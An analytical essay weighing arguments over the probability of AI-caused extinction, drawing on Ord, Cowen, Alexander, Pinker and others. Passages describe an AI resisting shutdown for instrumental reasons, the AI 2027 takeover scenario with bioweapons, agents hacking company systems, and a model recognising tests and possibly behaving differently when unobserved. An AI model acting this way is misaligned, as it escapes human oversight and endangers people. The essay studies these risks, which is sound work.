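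In their example, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks excellent, so you put the chance that it contains a serious flaw at one in a thousand. If it does, you think the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

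The same formula applies to an argument that AI catastrophe is impossible. A skeptic might be 95% sure of his argument and put the risk at 2% if it fails. The first term is zero, because there is no risk if the argument is sound, and the second is 0.05 × 0.02, so his total should be 0.1%. The total is zero only if he is certain that his argument is sound, or certain that there would be no catastrophe even if it failed.

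Ord and his colleagues wrote the paper because of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State started up, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis put the danger below two in a billion per year. Ord and his colleagues observed that this analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had even one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure.

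In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even in a universe where planets regularly blew up in this way, anybody able to think about the question would be living on one that hadn't. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than in the flawed analysis, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean that there is any danger.

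Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote in 2008 that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would pose "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That may be a fair account of what the physics implies if the physics is right, but it is absurd as a statement of how sure anyone can be about an argument in physics.

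The method's weakness is that P(X | not A) is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the collider, and it is no easier to estimate for AI. If the skeptic above says one in a million instead of 2%, his total falls from one in a thousand to one in 20 million. A critic can therefore get almost any answer by choosing that number. Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is.

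They are right, so the formula can't support a p(doom) of 10% or any other figure. It can still rule out zero, because that only requires the two unknown numbers to be above zero. It also counts against extreme pessimism. As Ord and colleagues note, someone with an argument that makes doom 99.9% certain should lower that estimate after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

Skeptics can also narrow the gap by using several independent arguments. The Geneva physicists argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy for matter to stop, and that if both claims were wrong, such black holes would already have destroyed old, dense stars. Any one of these arguments could hold even if the others failed. If a skeptic about AI has three independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three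 fail is only one in a thousand. That calculation doesn't apply if all three assume that AI will keep needing people to run its power stations, because an unexpected advance in robotics could then defeat them all.

Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that the pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. People have proposed mechanisms for AI, and the two sides should be arguing about whether those are plausible.

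### Zero by 2030 and zero for ever

It is much easier to defend the claim that the risk is near zero by 2030 than the claim that it is near zero over all time. Suppose a skeptic gives a 5% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by the end of 2030, and a 2% chance that, if they do, it kills everybody before that deadline. His estimate of the risk by 2030 is then 0.1%. He may also think that people will almost certainly build superintelligence one day. If he gives the same 2% chance that it then kills everybody, his estimate over all time is about 2%, which is twenty times higher but consistent with the first.

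Because the deadline is short, he can argue from evidence that he and his critics can both inspect. Somebody has to build the data centres, the chip factories and whatever machines would do an AI's work once people were gone, and four years isn't long for that. Researchers who expect recursive self-improvement will answer that the pace could change abruptly. That is a fair reply, and it is why his figure should be small rather than zero.

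"Ever" includes machines that nobody has designed yet, built by methods nobody has thought of. A skeptic's knowledge of 2026 models is hardly relevant to those machines, and the more his argument has to cover, the more likely it is to have missed something. Huang might be able to defend putting the risk at zero for 2030, but nobody could defend that claim without a date.

Forecasts by AI systems show the same spread over time. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction must be less likely, since it would include those deaths. It is hard to know how much weight these forecasts deserve, and Harford reports them only "for what it's worth". The project also makes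 forecasts about smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. People will be able to check those, and a good record on them would be a reason to take the forecasts about larger losses more seriously.

### "Literally zero" by 2050

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker with nearly 60,000 followers on X (not the Princeton computer scientist), has put the risk at zero for a later date. He isn't skeptical about what AI can do, and told Shapira in an interview that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. When asked for his p(doom), he first said "probably 0%" and "maybe 5% on the high end", then settled on "literally zero" for 2050.

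He also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favour of silicon. At one point he said all biological creatures might die, and soon afterwards he agreed that he had completely ruled out all humans dying.

These statements are consistent only if a person can survive the loss of his body as a mind running on a computer. In that case, the 5% is the chance that people will move from bodies to computers, and none of it counts as doom. If a human being is a living animal of a certain species, the same 5% is the chance of human extinction within 25 years, which is higher than many people worried about AI would give. Someone who says 0% and someone who says 5% could therefore forecast the same events and differ only in what they mean by "human".

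Prakash Narayanan's own assumptions don't support a risk of zero. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a copy of your mind would be you, and nobody knows whether it would feel anything. If he allows a 1% chance that the minds in silicon would not be surviving people, his chance of doom from this route alone is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To justify a zero, he would also need to be sure that everyone went willingly, because a machine that forced the change on people would have caused an existential catastrophe even if they lived through it.

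He bases his zero on the economic argument that no single AI can take control of the future, because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That might be a good reason for a low number, but the argument has some chance of being wrong, and a figure of zero leaves no room for error. His "literally zero" was also compatible with the end of the human body, which few people who heard it would have guessed.

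### The case against giving a number

Some people decline to play this game at all, and they don't necessarily think that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability should not be trusted without evidence. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask to see theirs. An insurer can answer with records of past accidents. There are no such records for extinction by AI, as Gold also objected, and substitutes such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution tell you very little about superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, although nobody has seen one hit Earth, because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the governments that regulate it will develop. With neither records nor a theory, forecasters are left with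 personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's record can sometimes justify trust in their judgement. But calling ten elections correctly doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction is about as far as alien landings are from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. They cite a months-long tournament in 2022 whose participants tried to persuade one another. The estimates of the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters still ended up at least a hundredfold apart, and the written reasons participants gave were speculation that anyone might produce rather than calculations.

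This is a strong case against precise figures, high or low, and it is aimed mainly at governments. A state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's intuition isn't such an explanation, even if it happens to be right.

They also suspect that the numbers run high, partly because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster will report the top of her range as a precaution. But some of the apparent inflation comes from averaging. If a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, her own probability should be about 5%, because the higher figure contributes nearly all of the average. Someone who is very unsure whether a risk is tiny will therefore usually arrive at a probability that isn't tiny, even if she isn't trying to be cautious.

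Governments can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. The paper argues that people who manage risks routinely have to extract rough, disputed probabilities from expert opinion, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison makes the AI forecasts look somewhat better grounded than they are, because the engineers had test data and earlier flights of the same machine, a good deal more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor don't fully explain what an official should go by instead of such estimates.

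Harford objects more to why people make predictions. He writes that they do it for small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to help anyone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what sort of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate total wouldn't have helped them foresee laptops. He doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI, but he thinks that conversation includes how to stop AI from killing everyone.

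An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, proposes replacing p(doom) with a close look at the ways a disaster could happen. It argues that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that their remedies do too. One of its examples is a 2025 study of how AI might cause extinction, by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's researchers ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, but thought an AI might cause extinction by secretly manufacturing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably asks why an AI that could take over factories to make the gases couldn't also use them to make warheads. More broadly, it argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable whether or not anyone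 survived.

Looking at particular paths to catastrophe would improve most arguments on both sides, but it can't give a total risk, because the list contains only the paths that somebody has thought of. Ord and colleagues give an example from 1954, when American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because their model had left out the reactions of one kind of lithium in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew. The physicists were some of the best alive, and they had built the bomb themselves. The *Breakthrough* article, which says its writers have no special knowledge of AI, relies heavily on the fact that the alarming incidents so far happened in training and testing and not in products on sale. That is some reassurance about the products, but it has little bearing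 on paths that no one has listed.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The best-known quarrel over refusing to put a number on AI risk took place between two bloggers in March 2023. One was Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes *Marginal Revolution*. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press when it was new. He therefore recommended responding to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism" and rating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge."

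Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023). He summarized the reasoning as saying that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have meant.

Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions hardly ever wipe out humanity, so we should keep to a very low figure until someone proves otherwise. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by the lack of any record of how such visits go. One can always find a record that seems relevant. No major invention since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he adds that each time an ape-like ancestor gave rise to a cleverer species, the cleverer one replaced it, which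 suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons is as hard as answering the original question.

Listing a hundred possible futures, one of which is extinction, doesn't give extinction a 1% chance, because the futures aren't equally likely and there is no fixed number of them. The crew of an approaching starship might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but thinking of more possibilities wouldn't make anyone safer.

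Alexander's last guess was that Cowen treats the risk from an unproven danger as zero. He recalls that early in 2020, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet looked for any. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and he wanted to know what number Cowen meant by "distant possibility". Anyone who might accuse Cowen of arrogance would hear the phrase as "not zero", while everybody else would hear "don't worry". Alexander suspected that no single number could fit both readings.

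In *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation". He said that Alexander had ignored his arguments about China and history, and his critical point that all this is happening anyway. He also said that Alexander had left out *Knightian uncertainty* and the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little any central planner can know. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where nobody can put odds on the outcome. If AI belongs in the second category, demanding a percentage is a mistake.

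"Therefore, it'll be fine" isn't a fair summary of Cowen's argument. Alexander quoted long passages of the essay but skipped the part in which Cowen raises an objection to his own view: would you board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land? Cowen answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the stable world that Americans have known since the Second World War is ending whatever they do about AI, and that if they hold back, China may build it instead, so they should at least get something in return for the disruption. He may be wrong about the politics, but his argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, and someone could put the risk at 33% and still accept it.

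Alexander's own rule for total ignorance isn't sound either. He writes that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it 50%. "AI kills everyone" then gets 50% when the only alternative is that it doesn't. But if that alternative is split into "AI makes life better" and "AI changes little", each of the three gets a third. The answer depends on how you happen to divide up the possible outcomes, which is the same objection he makes to counting the aliens' possible motives.

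But Alexander was right on the central point, because Cowen's agnosticism isn't consistent. Shortly before saying that no one can predict the longer-term effects of such changes, Cowen predicts that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad". His rule that all specific scenarios are unlikely also doesn't apply to extinction, which is an outcome that many specific scenarios could lead to. An engineered plague in a particular decade is one, and there may be others that no one has thought of. Each could be unlikely without extinction being unlikely, just as every ticket in a lottery is unlikely to win but someone may still win.

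### When a refusal hides a number

A museum director refuses to spend $1 million on sprinklers that would save a $100 million collection because, she says, nobody can estimate the chance of fire in such an unusual building. If money is all that matters, the sprinklers are worth buying whenever that chance is above 1%. By refusing, she is betting that the chance is lower, though she hasn't said so and may not realize it. She would have a better case if the sprinklers were likely to leak and ruin the paintings, because then refusing could make sense even if the chance of fire were fairly high.

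A person who says "no number is justified" is consistent if his conclusion would hold whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten. If it would hold only when the risk was low, he is assuming a low number and should give reasons for it, just as he should if he had stated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly meet this standard. They want policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That argument is like the objection about leaking sprinklers, and they can make it without a p(doom). But they also call such restrictions "unnecessary", which is hard to know without knowing that the danger is small or that the restrictions wouldn't reduce it. A reader commenting under the essay reasonably asks whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.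 Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasts might be too high but deliberately leave aside why they might be too low, because in their view the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That rule may suit a debate about legislation, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more open about the number behind her doubts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her saying that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". It also quotes her view that the lower of two well-known sets of forecasts, which puts the chance of extinction this century below half a percent, is probably closer to the truth. She couldn't rank the forecasts if we were entirely clueless, but she labels the ranking as her own assessment, and a listener can ask her what it is based on.

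Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway could be true even if the risk were high, and he has put money into research on keeping AI under control. But his advice that the danger "should not impress you very much" makes sense only if the risk is low, so he needs to give at least a ceiling, such as "below 1% this century", with reasons. His later remarks don't give one. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, links to an interview in which he argues that the worriers have to make a more convincing case. A Stanford blog post headed *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as having "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, which someone who put the chance at 20% could also say.

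It is reasonable for a skeptic to ask for a better case if he can describe one. If he says "show me a model that resists being switched off outside a test, and I'll worry more," his probability is above zero, even if he is reluctant to state it. A skeptic who won't give a number, and can't think of any discovery that would make him worry more, is in the same position as someone who starts Bayes' rule with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

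## Arguments that capable AI would not become a threat

Several of the reasons skeptics give for not worrying are meant to hold however capable AI becomes, so they don't depend on the failings of today's chatbots. If one of them is right, nobody has to wait and see what a superintelligence does. But a good argument might only lower the estimated risk from 20% to 2%, and a 2% chance that everyone dies is still a large risk.

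Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about several of these reasons in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied with an open letter that addressed Pinker's arguments and then his conduct. Pinker (2026) answered at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

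### Goals and intelligence

Most replies to the skeptics rest on two ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals, which doesn't determine what the goals are. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI system for designing medicines, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and rewarded it for toxicity instead. With its capability unchanged, the system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls orthogonality one of the "crucial underpinnings" of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for doom, in a piece with the same title as their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

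Instrumental convergence is the idea that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's goals unchanged. (One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.) In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it the goal of preserving itself.

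The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, but people often use it to support stronger conclusions. You can accept that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist and still think that no company is likely to make one, because companies train their models on human writing and correct them when they misbehave. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises one defence of the thesis for refuting only the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, which hardly any skeptic needs to claim.

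Instrumental convergence has limits too. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a large class of simple mathematical worlds, the best plan for most goals keeps many options open, which usually means not getting switched off. But the proof concerns perfect planners with goals drawn at random, and training produces neither. A system with a small, short-term goal, such as booking one flight by noon, also gains very little by seizing resources. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are good arguments against the claim that a clever machine must be harmless, but they don't show that it will do harm.

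### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker thinks people who predict doom misunderstand intelligence. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that they treat it as "a quantity of power" that increases from animals through dull and clever people to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, nobody can predict what lies beyond human intelligence by extending a scale that runs from mice to Einstein.

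People do talk the way he describes. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". But intelligence has no unit in which anyone could be a thousand times smarter than someone else.

Alexander replies that comparing intelligence doesn't require a unit. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He cites research suggesting that abilities rise together, in animals and in AI. For AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also describes a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be bigger than a person because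 size isn't one thing either. A snake, for instance, is long but not tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He adds that if AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, it only has to keep improving to overtake them even at what it does worst.

Alexander is right that a vague word can still rank things that are far apart. But the fact that abilities have risen together doesn't show how far they will rise, and he concedes that the curve must flatten somewhere. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. An AI that reasons brilliantly about a virus still has to wait for cells to grow. That would slow its work on a weapon, as it slows any laboratory, but wouldn't by itself stop it. A machine could also be dangerous without being good at everything, just as sailors wiped out the great auk despite swimming much worse than it did.

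A reader convinced by Pinker should lower her estimate of the chance of a sudden leap, in which a laboratory program becomes all-powerful within days. Suppose she had put 8% on a catastrophe from such a leap and 4% on slower catastrophes, including people using AI as a weapon. If she rules out the leap completely, she should still put 4% on the slower ones.

### Whether intelligence brings ambition

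In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints, Pinker calls it a fallacy "that intelligence implies a will to power", because the two traits merely happen to occur together in humans. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate one another.

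The orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any goal, supports the argument that a capable AI could completely lack ambition. But such an AI could still be a threat because of instrumental convergence: a machine with no interest in power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to something else.

Pinker replies that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. The first claim is mostly about what to call the machine, and the label doesn't affect how well it could plan. The second is a substantive argument, and it has become stronger since Bostrom's book came out in 2014. People then imagined a machine that took instructions too literally, like the god who granted King Midas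 his golden touch. Today's language models usually interpret a request as the person meant it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, expects a superintelligence to care about human values.

But it is possible to understand what people want without wanting it for them, as swindlers do. And Pinker's claim about what a sophisticated society would never do depends on how careful AI companies are. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that he admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release their products. The second admission weakens his argument about paperclips a good deal.

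People could also lose control without any machine seeking power. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the company's, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI can research, negotiate and manufacture better than its competitors' staff can, even when those staff use AI. Human managers only slow the firm down, so they stop directing it, and its competitors have to do the same. Over time the market may come to serve machines as much as people, or more. The essay leaves open whether people would then be rich and comfortable or irrelevant. The scenario is a plausible account of how humanity might lose control of its future, though not of how it might go extinct.

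If Pinker and LeCun are right, the chance that machines will conquer us out of pride is very close to zero. That should reassure anyone whose fears come from films, but it matters much less to someone who worries that an AI will take control as a means to an end, or that managers will hand control to AI because it is profitable.

### Whether software can want anything

Andreessen wrote that AI is maths and code that people build, own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come to life any more than your toaster will. He concluded that AI can't decide to kill us. This follows only if living things alone have goals and a machine without goals in this sense can't set about killing anyone.

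The second premise is false. A heat-seeking missile has no feelings about the plane it is chasing, but it turns when the plane turns. A chess program blocks its opponent's escapes without caring whether it wins. Philosophers can argue about whether either of them really wants anything, but the missile endangers the pilot either way. Safety depends on whether a system keeps steering towards an outcome when people try to prevent it, and software can do that.

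In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays a more technical version of the argument from an AI specialist. Before 2016 or so, researchers could teach a program to "want" something by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries millions of actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The paperclip story describes a machine of this kind. But the method has worked only in small, closed worlds such as video games, because the real world has too many possible situations for the program to learn from them all. Chatbots came from a different technique. If this is right, the only machines that can cope with the real world don't want anything.

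That description fit AI better a few years ago. Developers now combine the two methods by starting with a language model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, and then rewarding it for completing tasks. Nobody has shown that this will produce a system with stable, far-reaching goals, and there are good reasons to doubt that it necessarily will. Brown does think AI threatens civilisation, but not by becoming a superhuman intelligence.

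Even if it were certain that AI is not alive, as Andreessen argues, the estimated risk would hardly change, because lifeless things can pursue goals. The technical version of the argument could lower the estimate quite a lot, but only while companies build AI the way it describes.

### Whether anyone has described a route to extinction

Ng wrote in 2023 that he didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. In *Existential Risk?* he mentions one suggestion, that AI might launch nuclear weapons by itself, and observes that no nuclear power has publicly considered letting it. His doubt becomes an argument if we add the premise that somebody would have described a credible route by now if there were one.

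People have described routes to catastrophe. Pinker opens his November essay with one from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones.

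This story has many details, and each one makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. For the same reason, a skeptic who shows that the chemical spray wouldn't work has refuted only one version. Some parts of the story have a basis in fact, such as the drug-design system that proposed thousands of poisons. But a list of molecules on a computer is far from a working weapon, and even further from one that kills everybody.

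Worried researchers often reply that they don't need to explain how an AI would defeat people, just as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing how. But skill decides a chess game because the two sides start with equal armies. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the soldiers and the off switch. An AI might be skilful enough to overcome that advantage, but anyone who relies on the chess comparison is assuming that it would be.

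Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that machines deciding to wipe us out is a persistent theme of science fiction, but submarines and trips to the Moon were also science fiction before they were real. Its better argument is that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. The AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and AI could help against asteroids and famine too. These benefits are a serious reason not to stop building AI, but they don't show that the danger is small. A vaccine would have to reach people before the virus did, and a technology that could save millions of lives could still carry a 1% chance of killing everyone.

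Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos took seriously the worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, as Maciej Cegłowski recalls in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk skeptical of superintelligence. They had a specific mechanism in mind, a runaway reaction between nitrogen atoms, and they calculated that it wouldn't happen. They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Being unable to think of a way AI could become a threat is much weaker evidence of safety than ruling out a specific mechanism as they did.

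Failing to find a route by which AI will cause extinction is still some evidence that none exists, and how much depends on who has looked and how hard. You might give a 10% chance that there is such a route, and think a thorough search would find it 60% of the time if it existed. If that search finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers your estimate to about 4%. If the only search is one clever person thinking about it for a week, your estimate should hardly change.

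### Whether engineers will add safeguards in time

LeCun has compared AI to the jet engine. He told the BBC in 2023 that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable, and he expects them to do the same with AI, one improvement after another.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a close relative of this argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten anyone, people would have to pass several checkpoints: building it, giving it control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, letting it near weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off. They could stop at any of these. Pinker's advice in *Enlightenment Now* about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was simply not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in *Noema* in 2023 that an AI would want to preserve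 us because it would depend on us, as we depend on the plants that make our oxygen. And Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.)

Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives are nearly worthless, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and leave copies of itself all over the world before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is weaker than it looks, because they define a superintelligence as something that far surpasses people at almost everything and then credit it with whatever abilities it needs to win. If Pinker is right that intelligence is uneven and needs experiments,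 a real machine might be superb at hacking but poor at running a chip factory, and it would then need people for a long time.

The paper is more convincing about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system. Stopping at that point requires developers to recognise that a model will be dangerous, and then all of them must hold back. New models have often had abilities that their developers didn't predict. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

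A much smaller emergency partly answers Schmidt's question about noticing. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents which broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Both sides can reasonably claim this as evidence, because the company running the agents missed the attack, but another company caught it and humanity was never in danger.

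The history of aircraft doesn't entirely support LeCun. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, pumped water into another fuselage until it burst, and traced the fault to metal fatigue. What they learned made later jets safer. Learning this way requires failures that are small enough to survive and clear enough to study. AI has had many such failures so far, which is a point in LeCun's favour. The worry is that the first failure of a very powerful system could leave nobody able to investigate it.

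Another difference is that a fuselage behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told evaluators it thought they were testing it. A system that can recognise a test might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so a long run of good test results would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for aircraft.

Some skeptics argue that the real danger is human carelessness, greed and malice, so we should work on those instead of studying AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study the scenarios to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. That seems right, and we can afford to do both.

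Pinker, at least, doesn't assume AI will be safe without effort. According to ITHome, his September letter recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the two men, says Pinker treats AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. If that summary is fair, they disagree about how people will behave as much as about AI itself.

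An argument from safeguards can justify only as much confidence as we have in the people responsible for them. Someone who thinks that good engineering would cut the risk to 0.1%, that poor engineering would leave it at 10%, and that good engineering is 70% likely should put the total risk at about 3%. LeCun thinks that many AI labs don't understand basic cybersecurity, so he should be cautious about assuming a 70% chance of good engineering.

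### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ng cites, lists "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". Ng adds that worrying about runaway machines takes regulators' time away from privacy and monopolies, which suits large technology companies. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

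Even if all this is true, it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. A fire drill takes pupils away from a mathematics lesson, which may be a reason to hold fewer drills but isn't evidence that the school can't burn down. Doctorow has a separate reason for his view. He doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. Without a reason like that, calling the danger a distraction doesn't answer a question about the danger.

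Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms in any case.

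These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading some headlines. They couldn't measure how legislators spend their time or which researchers get funding, and attention is scarcer in those settings than in a questionnaire.

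For politics, Swoboda and colleagues rely on examples. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that public interest in present harms had held steady or grown. These examples make it hard to believe that concern about extinction had crowded out everything else by 2024. But there are only a few of them, and they predate the alarm of September 2026. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, which might do little to prevent extinction.

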